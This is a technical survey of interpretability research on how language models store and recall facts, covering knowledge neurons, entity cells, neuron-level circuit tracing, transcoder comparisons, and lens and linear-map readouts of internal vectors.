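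Yu and Ananiadou compute each probability by multiplying the vector by the output matrix and applying the softmax, as if the model stopped at that layer. They use the score to find neurons that promote the answer directly, which they call value neurons. The score can't identify neurons that act through later layers, which they call query neurons, so they look for those by measuring how closely an earlier neuron's output matches the incoming weights of a value neuron.

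The answer to each question was a language, capital, country, colour, number or month. Zeroing the ten highest-scoring MLP neurons for each question lowered the average probability of the right answer from 21.5% to 9.2% in Llama-7B and from 7.1% to 3.4% in GPT2-large. Zeroing 100 MLP neurons and 200 similar units inside attention heads reduced that probability by more than 99% in both models, while zeroing the same number of random neurons reduced it by 0.14%. Zeroing 1,000 query neurons in the lower layers reduced it by about 95%.

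Llama-7B has more than 350,000 MLP neurons, so 100 is a very small share. But random neurons are a weak control, and many of the value neurons were not specific to one fact. About 14% of the top 300 in Llama-7B, and 28% in GPT2-large, recurred in more than half of the questions with the same type of answer. One GPT2-large neuron promoted Chile, Nicaragua, Finland, Ireland and several other countries. Such a neuron helps the model name a country but does not determine which one. Yu and Ananiadou also did not compare their score with gradient-based methods or causal mediation analysis, so it is unclear whether the score identifies the same neurons as Dai and colleagues' method.

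Other researchers kept using integrated gradients. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) used them to find neurons tied to knowledge about social bias. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) used them to follow recall during reasoning in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Its questions included "Who is the chairperson of the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice?", which requires the model to recall that General Motors makes the car and that Mary Barra chairs the company. The study averaged each neuron's score over all the tokens of an answer and found 22 to 28 neurons per fact.

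The researchers kept 1,072 questions for which all three models knew both facts separately. Zeroing the neurons for both facts made 64% to 92% of the correct answers wrong, compared with 4% to 26% for random neurons. Amplifying the neurons for both facts corrected 31% to 38% of the wrong answers, compared with 1% to 18% for random neurons. The researchers conclude that failed recall causes more than a third of the reasoning errors.

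Part of this result could occur without any improvement in reasoning. The search chose the second fact's neurons because they make "Mary Barra" more likely, and "Mary Barra" is also the answer to the full question, so amplifying them could produce the right name directly. The first fact's neurons are a better test of reasoning, since the search chose them for "General Motors". Zeroing only these neurons still made 32% to 38% of the right answers wrong. Amplifying them corrected 18% to 21% of the wrong answers, but in Llama 2, amplifying a larger set of random neurons corrected nearly as many.

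### Niu and colleagues' critique

The case for knowledge neurons rests on finding a few neurons per fact and showing that these neurons affect the model's answer. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the same evidence would appear for grammar rather than facts. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". They ran the same search on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 2, and reported the BERT results in most detail.

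Grammar also localised to individual neurons in BERT. One neuron in layer 9 appeared in every search with "these" or "those" and never with "this" or "that". Another, in layer 10, appeared in most searches with "this" or "that" and never with "these" or "those". Suppressing the plural neuron also made "two", "both" and "several" less likely, although the search had not used those words. The grammar neurons were in the same top layers as the fact neurons and had similar localisation scores. Niu and colleagues infer that the model may handle facts and grammar by the same mechanism.

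They then tested how much the neurons matter by suppressing them. The share of sentence pairs in which BERT preferred the grammatical word fell from 100% to 94.8%, the largest drop in any of the four sets of sentences for which they report this test. For facts, they cite earlier tests in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. They conclude that the neurons shift probabilities but that the rest of the model determines the final prediction.

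Even the grammar neurons did not follow a grammatical rule. Suppressing the plural neuron made "scattered" less likely, although the word can also modify a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". "Scattered" appears more often with plural nouns, so the neuron seems to track which words occur together.

Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, Meng and colleagues' method for rewriting a fact in an MLP's weights. It succeeded on the edited prompts at least 96% of the time in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, but the changes often did not carry over to equivalent statements. After an edit made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues argue that someone who knows a fact would accept its equivalents, and that the MLPs therefore store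 "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

The grammar result is a good objection to the method, because it shows that finding a few influential neurons is not evidence of a stored fact in particular. It doesn't show that the neurons hold no facts, since MLPs could store both facts and grammar. The similarity between the results for facts and grammar is also less striking than it looks, because Niu and colleagues adjusted the threshold until they had two to five neurons, as Dai and colleagues had done. However, Niu and colleagues added a similarity measure that does not depend on the threshold.

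The small effect on final predictions shows that these neurons alone do not determine the answer. The fact could still be spread over more neurons, or other components could make up for the loss. The argument from equivalent statements depends on what "knowledge" means. A model could store (Canada, capital, Ottawa) in one direction only, and Meng and colleagues had already noted that the reversed form of a fact needs a separate edit. The failure on "tooth pain" is harder to dismiss, because the direction is the same and only the wording of the subject differs.

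### Influence without storage

*Darkness Visible* (2026) makes the related objection that integrated gradients measure a neuron's influence, and a neuron can be influential without storing anything. The paper compares such neurons to highway signs, which affect where drivers go but do not contain the destinations. It repeated Dai and colleagues' method on 20 prompts in one layer of 3,072 neurons. If the neurons stored facts, the method should have selected different neurons for prompts about Paris, Jupiter and gold. Instead, eight neurons each appeared among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts. Zeroing the top 20 raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average.

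That rise is puzzling, because zeroing only one neuron with a high positive score should lower the probability. Either the 20 neurons interact, or the replication computed the scores differently. The experiment is also small, and Dai and colleagues found almost no overlap between the neurons for different relations in BERT. But their refinement step compares paraphrases of one fact, so it would not remove a neuron that is active for every fact.

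### Neurons for entities instead of facts

Defenders can answer part of the critique with the 2024 reasoning study, which tested whether knowledge neurons respond to a fact or only to the word it ends in. The study measured the 26 neurons for (France, capital, Paris) on eight sentences that the models completed with "Paris". Their average activation was 1.98 to 2.27 on sentences stating France's capital and 1.10 to 1.80 on sentences about something else, such as the Louvre. The neurons therefore do more than promote a word, though this evidence covers only one fact and they stayed fairly active on the other sentences.

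The best reply comes from Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, who looked for neurons that represent a subject. They call these entity cells, after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person. Dai and colleagues had kept the relation fixed and varied the wording. Yona and colleagues varied the relation, with prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and looked for the neuron that was most strongly and consistently active at the end of the name. If $z$ is a neuron's activation relative to its usual range, they ranked neurons by

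$$S = \frac{\text{mean}(z)^2}{\text{std}(z)}.$$

They did this for 200 well-known entities in Qwen2.5-7B, and for 99% of them the top neuron was in the first six of 28 layers. They then multiplied that neuron's activation by negative numbers, down to −3. For Barack Obama, this reduced a normalised recall score from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this test. The test is harsher than ablation because a negative multiplier pushes the model away from the entity as well as removing the neuron's contribution, so passing it does not show that the neuron is necessary.

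To test whether activating a single cell is enough to recall a fact, the researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X an average entity vector and then activated one entity's cell. They used 109 questions for which the model's top five predictions had included the right answer when the name was present. Activating the right cell brought the answer back into the top five for 63.3% of them, compared with 1.8% for another entity's cell. The researchers chose the activation strength separately for each entity, up to 200 times the normal difference from the average, and they acknowledge that this may inflate the result.

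Most misspellings of Obama's name led to the same neuron, and "Paris" written in several scripts also led to a single neuron. This partly answers the complaint about sensitivity to wording, but the neurons do not always distinguish between entities. Troy and Helen of Troy have the same top neuron, and so do Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. Since the search uses activations at the last token of the name, some neurons may partly represent a word in the name.

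The results are much weaker outside the Qwen family:

| Model | Cells that passed suppression (of 200) | Of these, passed activation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In OLMo-7B, suppressing a cell also affected the control entity. Qwen models had already stood out in Choe and colleagues' causal tracing, so treating Qwen2.5-7B as typical would be risky.

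Part of the thesis still holds. A few neurons can have a large effect on recall, and in at least one model a single neuron can be selective for a subject. But the search for Obama's cell was for a neuron that stays active whatever the prompt asks about him, and Yona and colleagues take the loss of recall after suppressing it as a sign that it is on the route to many facts about him. The cell therefore seems to give access to those facts without holding any one of them. The neurons that Dai and colleagues found are instead at the end of the computation, where the model produces the answer, and none of these experiments shows that such a neuron stores the link between France and Paris. Arora and colleagues do not rely on that claim in their 2026 work on neuron circuits, because they treat each neuron as one step in a longer computation.

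## Tracing circuits through neurons instead of dictionary features

A circuit is a small part of a model's computation that is enough to produce one behaviour, such as answering "Austin" to a question about Texas. Its nodes are individual units and its edges are the influences of earlier units on later ones. A neuron at two token positions counts as two nodes because it may have a different function at each. Researchers who trace circuits in this much detail have mostly used features from sparse autoencoders or transcoders as nodes, because they assumed that circuits of neurons would be too large to understand. Arora and colleagues tested this assumption and argue that neuron circuits can be just as small.

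Tracing circuits through neurons saves the compute needed to train a dictionary. Another reason to use neurons is that circuits of learned features may reflect the chosen abstractions as well as the model's mechanisms, as Gao, Rajaram and colleagues warn in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). Neurons are parts of the model itself, although researchers still have to choose which ones to include and how to describe them.

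### Faithfulness and completeness

To test a circuit, Arora and colleagues leave its nodes alone and set every other node to its average activation over a dataset. They also do the reverse, averaging the circuit's nodes and leaving the others alone. Let $m(M)$ be the intact model's average logit difference, $m(\varnothing)$ the value with every node averaged, $m(C)$ the value with only the circuit intact, and $m(\bar C)$ the value with only the circuit averaged. Then

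$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a low completeness score is good, despite the name. Suppose the logit difference is 5 in the intact model and 1 when every node is set to its average value. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the model without the circuit gives 1.4, the circuit's completeness is 0.1.

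Faithfulness tests whether the circuit as a whole is sufficient for the behaviour, and completeness tests whether it is necessary. If a model has two separate routes to an answer and the circuit includes only one, the circuit can be perfectly faithful, but the completeness test will show that the rest of the model still answers correctly without it. Neither score tests specificity, because neither involves any other behaviour. When the nodes are MLP neurons, the attention heads keep working in both tests, so a faithful set of neurons is sufficient only with attention intact.

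### Before and after the down-projection

Most earlier comparisons between neurons and dictionary features used the MLP's output, after the down-projection, as the "neuron" baseline. Arora and colleagues used the activations before the down-projection. Circuits of these activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of outputs at similar faithfulness and completeness, even though each MLP in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 activations and only 4,096 output coordinates.

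The likely reason is that the MLP's nonlinear function acts on each activation separately, which favors using individual neurons for distinct purposes. Researchers call such a set of coordinates a privileged basis. No comparable function acts separately on each output coordinate. When a neuron fires, it adds its whole outgoing vector to the residual stream, which changes nearly every output coordinate a little, so preserving that neuron's contribution would take thousands of output nodes. Arora and colleagues offer the privileged basis as a hypothesis, but the attribution scores are consistent with it, with a wider spread and more outliers for activations than for outputs.

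The choice between MLP outputs and neurons also affects which layers appear in the circuit. The highest-scoring MLP outputs were almost all in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring neurons were spread more evenly through the model. This could matter a lot for factual recall, because a method that finds only the last two layers would miss enrichment at the subject.

### How RelP scores a neuron

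Arora and colleagues first ranked the neurons with integrated gradients, averaging over ten backward passes. The circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. They eliminated this difference by switching to relevance patching (RelP). They developed the method at the same time as Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, who introduced it in *RelP* (2025).

The method needs one backward pass:

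1. Run the model normally and save its activations.
2. For the backward pass, treat three quantities as constants at their saved values: the attention weights, the number that each normalisation step divides by, and the sigmoid factor in the MLP's nonlinear function.
3. Halve the gradient wherever the MLP multiplies two values that both depend on its input.
4. Multiply each neuron's gradient by the difference between its activations on the original prompt $x$ and a contrasting prompt $x'$.

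The score of a neuron $v$ is therefore

$$\text{RelP}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{frozen}}}{\partial v},$$

where $m_{\text{frozen}}$ is the logit difference computed with those constants. If there is no contrasting prompt, $v(x')$ is zero. The formula has the same form as attribution patching and differs only in the gradient.

The halving in step 3 prevents double counting. Ignoring the frozen factor, suppose a gated neuron multiplies 3 by 2 to get 6. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives $3 \times 2 = 6$ for the first and $2 \times 3 = 6$ for the second, a total of 12 instead of 6. Halving the gradients gives 3 and 3, which add up to 6. Without this rule, every gated MLP on a path would double the path's score, and ten of them would multiply it by 1,024. Halving keeps the total score the same from layer to layer. Arora and colleagues also call this property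 "completeness", but it is unrelated to the completeness of a circuit.

Freezing the attention weights makes them constants in the backward pass, so a neuron's score omits its effect on which positions an attention head attends to. This matters for factual recall because, in Geva and colleagues' three-stage account, attention uses the relation to extract the right fact from the subject's vector. A neuron that helps by directing attention to the subject could be essential and still get a low score. Kramár and colleagues' version of attribution patching does not freeze the attention weights.

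The direct evidence for RelP's accuracy comes from 100 prompts in a name-copying task like the one with John and Mary. *RelP* reports that the method agreed with activation patching more closely than ordinary attribution patching did, particularly for the residual stream and MLP outputs, across GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models. The advantage is less clear in Arora and colleagues' own test on a benchmark of larger components (whole attention heads and MLPs). In Llama 3.1, RelP's average error was 0.08, compared with 0.10 for the better form of integrated gradients, but a plain form of attribution patching also scored 0.08.

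### About 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement

The main comparison with sparse autoencoders used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to choose the right verb after a phrase, such as "have" rather than "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence templates, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of prompts to rank the nodes and 40 other pairs to test the circuit, adding nodes in order of their scores.

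With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. This is a tiny fraction of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons, each of which could appear at several token positions. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features were about the same size, even though they could include the autoencoder's error term as a node. The neurons kept their advantage over MLP outputs when the researchers ranked nodes without contrasting prompts. In Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, neuron circuits were also far smaller than circuits of MLP outputs and nearly as small as those of sparse autoencoder features.

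This benchmark tests subject-verb agreement, not factual recall. One grammatical rule covers all the sentences, so the same neurons can serve every prompt. Recalling that Paris is the capital of France must depend on different information in the weights from recalling that Tokyo is the capital of Japan, and a circuit that works for one fact may be useless for the other. The 200-neuron figure is therefore not an estimate of how many neurons a fact needs. Niu and colleagues had already found that grammar localises to individual neurons in BERT, so agreement is a fairly favourable test for tracing circuits through neurons.

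A short list of neurons can also have complicated connections. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and ranked the connections between them, using RelP with the gradient blocked at intermediate MLPs so that each score measured a direct effect. The circuit needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%, which is too many for anyone to read. They acknowledge that the neurons alone in a reasonably comprehensive circuit are too numerous for a person to interpret easily.

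### Dallas, Texas, Austin

To study factual recall, Arora and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to connect Dallas with Texas and Texas with Austin. Lindsey and colleagues had used similar questions in 2025 to trace circuits with cross-layer transcoders, and Arora and colleagues wanted to know whether neurons would reveal the same steps.

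They scored neurons by their contribution to the sum of the five highest logits and kept those that contributed at least 0.5% of that sum. This measure is looser than the logit difference, because a neuron that raises "Austin", "Texas" and "Dallas" equally gets a high score even though it doesn't favour the right answer over the other two.

The search returned 257 neurons for the Dallas question. A language model had written a short description of each neuron from examples of text that activated it. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 neurons with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups.

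| Group | Neurons | What the descriptions mention |
|---|---:|---|
| Capital | 6 | the word "capital", in English or several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | the word "state"; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | phrases that include "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | among others, words ending in "un" |

The groups match the categories that Lindsey and colleagues had found in a different model. Arora and colleagues call this match striking, but it is less so because they already knew those categories when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons. The group names also simplify the neuron descriptions. For example, one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mostly to Houston.

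The descriptions are also an unreliable way to decide which neurons matter. In a separate experiment on addition, one neuron's scores separated sums ending in 1 from other sums almost perfectly, but its description was about the word "and" before lists. Some of the 234 neurons left out of the Texas groups could have equally misleading descriptions.

Arora and colleagues also excluded 12 neurons by hand before drawing the circuits. These neurons appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions, and the researchers judged that they carried no useful information about any particular task. Leaving them out makes the graph easier to read, but a neuron that is always active can still be necessary. In a much smaller experiment, *Darkness Visible* had found a similar set of neurons that scored highly for unrelated facts.

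The best evidence for the groups comes from steering. Arora and colleagues multiplied each group's activations by a fixed number between −4 and 4, selected separately for each group, and let the model recompute its answer. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top prediction in a way that fitted the group's supposed role. When they suppressed the two "Texas" neurons, for example, the model named the capital of a different state. As with the negative multipliers in Yona and colleagues' experiments on entity cells, these results show that the groups influence the answer, not that the model needs them to produce it. They report steering results for this circuit, but not faithfulness or completeness.

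Steering the "state" group did not change the top prediction, even though all six of its neurons had scored above the attribution threshold and their descriptions fitted the question. High attribution and a sensible label are evidently not enough to show that a group matters. The model may not need the word "state" once it has connected Dallas with Texas, or other neurons may carry the same information.

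### The neuron that turns capitals into states

Arora and colleagues then tested a single neuron, neuron 8079 in layer 23, on all 50 questions. It had the highest score in the "say a capital" group, and its description was about the word "is" in sentences on state capitals. They multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.25, and measured the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city in the question. Changing this neuron alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most questions. The range includes zeroing and doubling but no negative values, so the intervention is milder than steering whole groups.

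Dictionary features give a similar result. *The Residual Stream*, published by Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, reports that suppressing a group of "capital" features on the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" changed the answer to "Texas". Tracing neurons and tracing dictionary features therefore lead to the same conclusion, that the model works out the state first and can output it if something interrupts the step to the capital.

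The neuron can't store the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, because it has the same effect on questions about many other states. It seems to help compute the relation "capital of", or perhaps just to make capitals more likely than states as answers. The information linking Texas to Austin must be elsewhere. It could be in the connections between the "Texas" neurons and the "say Austin" neurons, but the steering experiments didn't test this because they changed neurons, not connections.

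So this circuit shows much about the steps of recall but very little about storage. It also covers only one relation, in one model, on questions that require an extra step of reasoning. A simpler test of factual recall would score circuits for many single facts by faithfulness and completeness, then check whether the model can still recall other capitals after the circuit for one capital is ablated.

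### Transcoder features that are really neurons

If neurons and dictionary features lead to such similar circuits, the features may partly be copies of the neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested this with 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

A transcoder feature's encoder and decoder vectors play the same roles as a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. A gated neuron has two incoming vectors. Shabalin and Piotrowski show that when it fires strongly, it responds approximately to their sum or their difference, depending on the sign of its activation. They therefore count each neuron as two units, one for positive and one for negative activations. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with the same neuron. Cosine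 similarity is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

Neuron features are a minority of each dictionary, but on average they fire more than ten times as often as other features. The table gives their share at a layer about two-thirds of the way through some of the models, with a threshold of 0.6.

| Model | Share of dictionary | Share of feature activations |
|---|---:|---:|
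| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 8.0% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.2% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.0% | 38.0% |

In late layers, about half or more of the features active at any moment usually correspond to single neurons. These single-neuron features also make up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of attribution graphs for every transcoder except one, for which the figure is about 38%. This largely explains why Arora and colleagues could recover a familiar circuit without a dictionary.

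The overlap is much smaller in early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, it starts near zero and passes 50% only around the middle of the model. Geva and colleagues found that early MLPs do most of the enrichment at the subject, so neurons and transcoder features may overlap least when the model gathers facts about the subject and most when it produces an answer.

### The features that match no neuron

Shabalin and Piotrowski give three reasons to suspect that the remaining features are products of the training method rather than real structure that neurons obscure.

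Most transcoder features change when training starts from a different random seed. Researchers trained pairs of transcoders of several sizes on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. When each transcoder had about 256,000 features, only 20,400 recurred in the second one, and 12,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, only 22,000 recurred. The layer's MLP has 20,480 neurons, counting each sign separately, so a dictionary fifty times as large had roughly as many stable features as the MLP has neurons.

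Another reason comes from the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes in an MLP's input change its output. A transcoder that had learned the MLP's computation should have a similar Jacobian. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the whole transcoder and the neuron features alone both scored about 0.3, while the other features alone scored about 0.05.

Finally, with one of the two training methods, features that matched no neuron stayed fairly close to their random starting directions (median cosine similarity 0.48), while those that matched a neuron moved to directions unrelated to their starting ones. This point is weaker than the first two because most active features of both kinds moved a long way with the other method.

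These results do not justify dismissing every feature that is not a neuron feature. In the largest pair of transcoders, 11,500 of the 22,000 recurring features did not meet the researchers' definition of a neuron feature, and something in the model or the data must have made them recur. The Jacobian also measures only the effects of very small changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test whether the match would be better under larger interventions such as ablation.

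Some of the other features clearly represent things that single neurons do not. The researchers took 1,500 two-word phrases from web text and looked for the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each one. The chosen feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, compared with close to zero for the chosen neuron. Many subjects of facts have names of two or more words, so this could be a weakness of neurons for studying recall, although Yona and colleagues did find single neurons for some famous names in Qwen2.5-7B. Gemma 3 4B also used three polysemantic neurons when translating the Russian word for "red", and the transcoder had features that combined two to four neurons into a cleaner unit for the colour.

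The researchers found a similar trade-off when they replaced the MLPs with only their most active neurons. Without any correction, this badly distorted the model's predictions. After they trained a linear correction for each layer, the predictions stayed closer to the original model's than with transcoders, even though the transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately. The best neuron-based replacement therefore still needs some training, but much of the transcoders' extra accuracy seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

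None of these tests used fact triples. The case studies covered line breaks, addition and the translation of "red". The researchers did not check whether the features that match no neuron contribute to answers such as "Paris".

### Dictionaries tested against known neurons

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows the right units in advance, so when dictionary features and neurons give different results, it is hard to tell which to trust. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a model whose right units are much better known. It has five layers with 8,192 MLP neurons each, and only the eight most active neurons in a layer can fire at each token. Each layer's MLP output is therefore a sum of at most eight known vectors.

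Its neurons are also easier to interpret. A language model given a neuron's description could predict which passages would activate the neuron with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary transformer with the same training loss and 50% by chance. The circuits were also small, with a median of 12 neurons enough to reproduce the prediction on 15 test prompts. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons gave 95% of the model's normal probability for "eat", and zeroing those 11 reduced the probability to 20% of normal.

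The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features, eight of them active at a time. The best-matching transcoder features had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the neurons' true output vectors, compared with 0.465 for the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder still matched better when they changed the number of active features or the training method. A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a vector well with directions the model does not use, while a transcoder also has to learn which inputs produce which outputs.

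Sparse autoencoders did worse than transcoders in this test. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with sparse autoencoders on the grammar benchmark, which was an easier comparison than transcoders would have been. But even the transcoder recovered the neurons imperfectly in nearly ideal conditions, with the right number of features and the right number active.

An ordinary MLP neuron can mix many functions, which is a reason for caution about tracing circuits through neurons. Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the same model's sparse layer, which has eight times as many. Each neuron in the smaller MLP drew 80% of its activity from about 150 of the sparse neurons. One such neuron combined body parts, verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in" after "together", and expressions of time. A sparse neuron's function was also spread over about 20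 neurons in the smaller MLP.

The sparse model was trained only on simple children's stories and, as the researchers note, is too small to represent world knowledge, so these numbers may not apply to facts in Llama. But if Llama's neurons are mixed in a similar way, a circuit could reliably reproduce an answer even if most of its neurons also take part in unrelated behaviours. Steering neuron 8079 might then affect much more than state capitals, and the experiment could not have detected this because all 50 of its questions were about capitals.

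## Reading facts from internal vectors with lenses and linear maps

A neuron may mix many functions, but whatever it contributes ends up in the residual stream, so some researchers read the stream directly. They consider a fact located wherever a simple map can decode it. If such a map decodes "Paris" from the vector at "is" in "The capital of France is" at layer 20 but not at layer 15, the answer probably reached that position between those layers. Researchers can check every layer and position this way after a single run of the model, without corrupting the prompt or deciding which components to replace.

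A lens maps an intermediate vector to scores over the vocabulary. The main lenses differ in how they account for the layers the vector has not yet passed through.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens simply skips those layers. It takes $h_\ell$, the residual stream vector after layer $\ell$, and applies the model's final normalisation and its output matrix $W_U$:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

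This works if layer $\ell$ represents "Paris" along the same direction as the last layer does, but training doesn't require it to. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) summarises tests by Belrose and colleagues, who found that the logit lens favours some tokens over others, is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

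Belrose and colleagues' alternative, the tuned lens, adds a trained correction for each layer:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

Training adjusts the matrix $A_\ell$ and the bias $b_\ell$ until the result matches the model's final output as closely as possible.

A lens can predict a model's output well but describe its internal vector poorly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared lenses on a question that required Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify Mars before answering "red". The logit lens gave "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, but meaningless fragments in the lower ones. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model, which obscured the intermediate step. In the earliest layers, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage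 came from its bias, which is the same for every input and so can't contain information about a particular one. The tuned lens can therefore predict better than the logit lens in those layers even if the model hasn't recalled any fact.

### Direct logit attribution

Lenses read the whole vector at a position. Direct logit attribution splits the final vector into the terms that add up to it, the token's embedding and each block's output at that position. Let $c$ be one of those terms, $u_w$ the row of the output matrix for token $w$, and $s$ the number by which the final normalisation divides, held at its value in this run. Leaving out other details of the normalisation, the logit is

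$$\text{logit}(w) = \sum_c \frac{u_w \cdot c}{s},$$

and a component's contribution to the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is $(u_{\text{Paris}} - u_{\text{Rome}})\cdot c\,/\,s$. If an attention head adds 3 to the logit of "Paris" and 1 to that of "Rome", it contributes 2.

The contributions add up to the model's actual logits, but they include only direct effects. An MLP at "France" adds its output to the vector at "France", which is not a term in the sum at "is". Even if that MLP supplied all the information about the capital, its direct contribution would be zero, and the effect would be attributed to the attention heads that carried the information to "is". Direct logit attribution is therefore a method for studying readout. Yu and Ananiadou's neuron score has the same limitation.

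### Patchscopes

Patchscopes uses the model itself to put a vector into words. Researchers save a vector from one prompt, run the model on a second prompt and replace the vector at a chosen token with the saved one. The second prompt might show words being repeated, as in "cat → cat; hello → hello; x →", with the saved vector inserted at "x". The model's continuation is the readout. Other prompts can elicit a description of the entity the vector represents or one of its attributes.

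Unlike the tuned lens, this method needs no training, and it can return phrases as well as single tokens. However, it passes the vector through the model's remaining layers, which can recall facts that the vector does not contain. If the vector only identifies France and the second prompt asks for the capital, those layers can recall "Paris", so a correct answer does not show that "Paris" was already in the vector. Gurnee and colleagues warn that free-text descriptions of activations in general carry an added risk of confabulation.

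Like activation patching, Patchscopes overwrites an activation. But it does so while the model runs on a second prompt, so it can't show whether the model used the vector to answer the first.

### Relations as linear maps

In 2023, Hernandez and colleagues asked whether the step from subject to object could be as simple as a matrix multiplication. For each relation, they looked for one matrix $W$ and one bias $b$ such that

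$$o \approx W s + b,$$

where $s$ is the vector at the subject's last token in an intermediate layer and $o$ is the final vector from which the model predicts the object. The map for "plays the instrument", for example, should turn the vector for Miles Davis into one that decodes to "trumpet".

They obtained the map from the model's own derivatives. Near an example subject $s_0$, the first-order approximation is

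$$o(s) \approx o(s_0) + J\,(s - s_0),$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of $o$ with respect to $s$. This has the required form, with $W = J$ and $b = o(s_0) - J s_0$. Averaging over a handful of examples gives one map for the relation.

The maps reproduced the model's predictions for most subjects in just under half of the relations that Hernandez and colleagues tested. As a causal check, they ran the map backwards. To replace the object $o$ with another object $o'$, they changed the subject vector by approximately

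$$\Delta s = W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

and let the model continue. The edits tended to work best for relations whose maps also predicted the model's answers well.

For those relations, the step from an enriched subject vector to the answer is close to linear, which fits the last stage of Geva and colleagues' three-stage account. It is less clear that the subject vector already contained the answer, because $W$ comes from the layers after $s$, and Meng and colleagues argue that a matrix can itself store associations. Part of the link between Miles Davis and the trumpet could therefore be in $W$. The relations that did not fit also weaken the view that facts are wherever a simple map can decode them, because the model may still recall those facts in a way that no single linear map reproduces.

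### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues used the same approximation to build a lens for the whole vocabulary, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens. For each layer, they averaged the Jacobian from the residual stream at that layer to the residual stream at the final layer:

$$J_\ell = \operatorname{mean}_{\,i \le j}\;\frac{\partial h_L[j]}{\partial h_\ell[i]}.$$

Here $h_\ell[i]$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $L$ is the final layer. The average covers every position $i$ in 1,000 passages of ordinary text and every position $j$ from $i$ onwards. The readout is then

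$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix.

They describe the lens as measuring a causal effect to first order: adding a small vector $\delta$ to $h_\ell$ changes the final vector by approximately the Jacobian times $\delta$. The tuned lens lacks this causal basis because it only learns which outputs tend to accompany which vectors. Averaging the Jacobian over many passages separates a vector's general tendency to make the model output "Paris", now or later, from its effect in one sentence.

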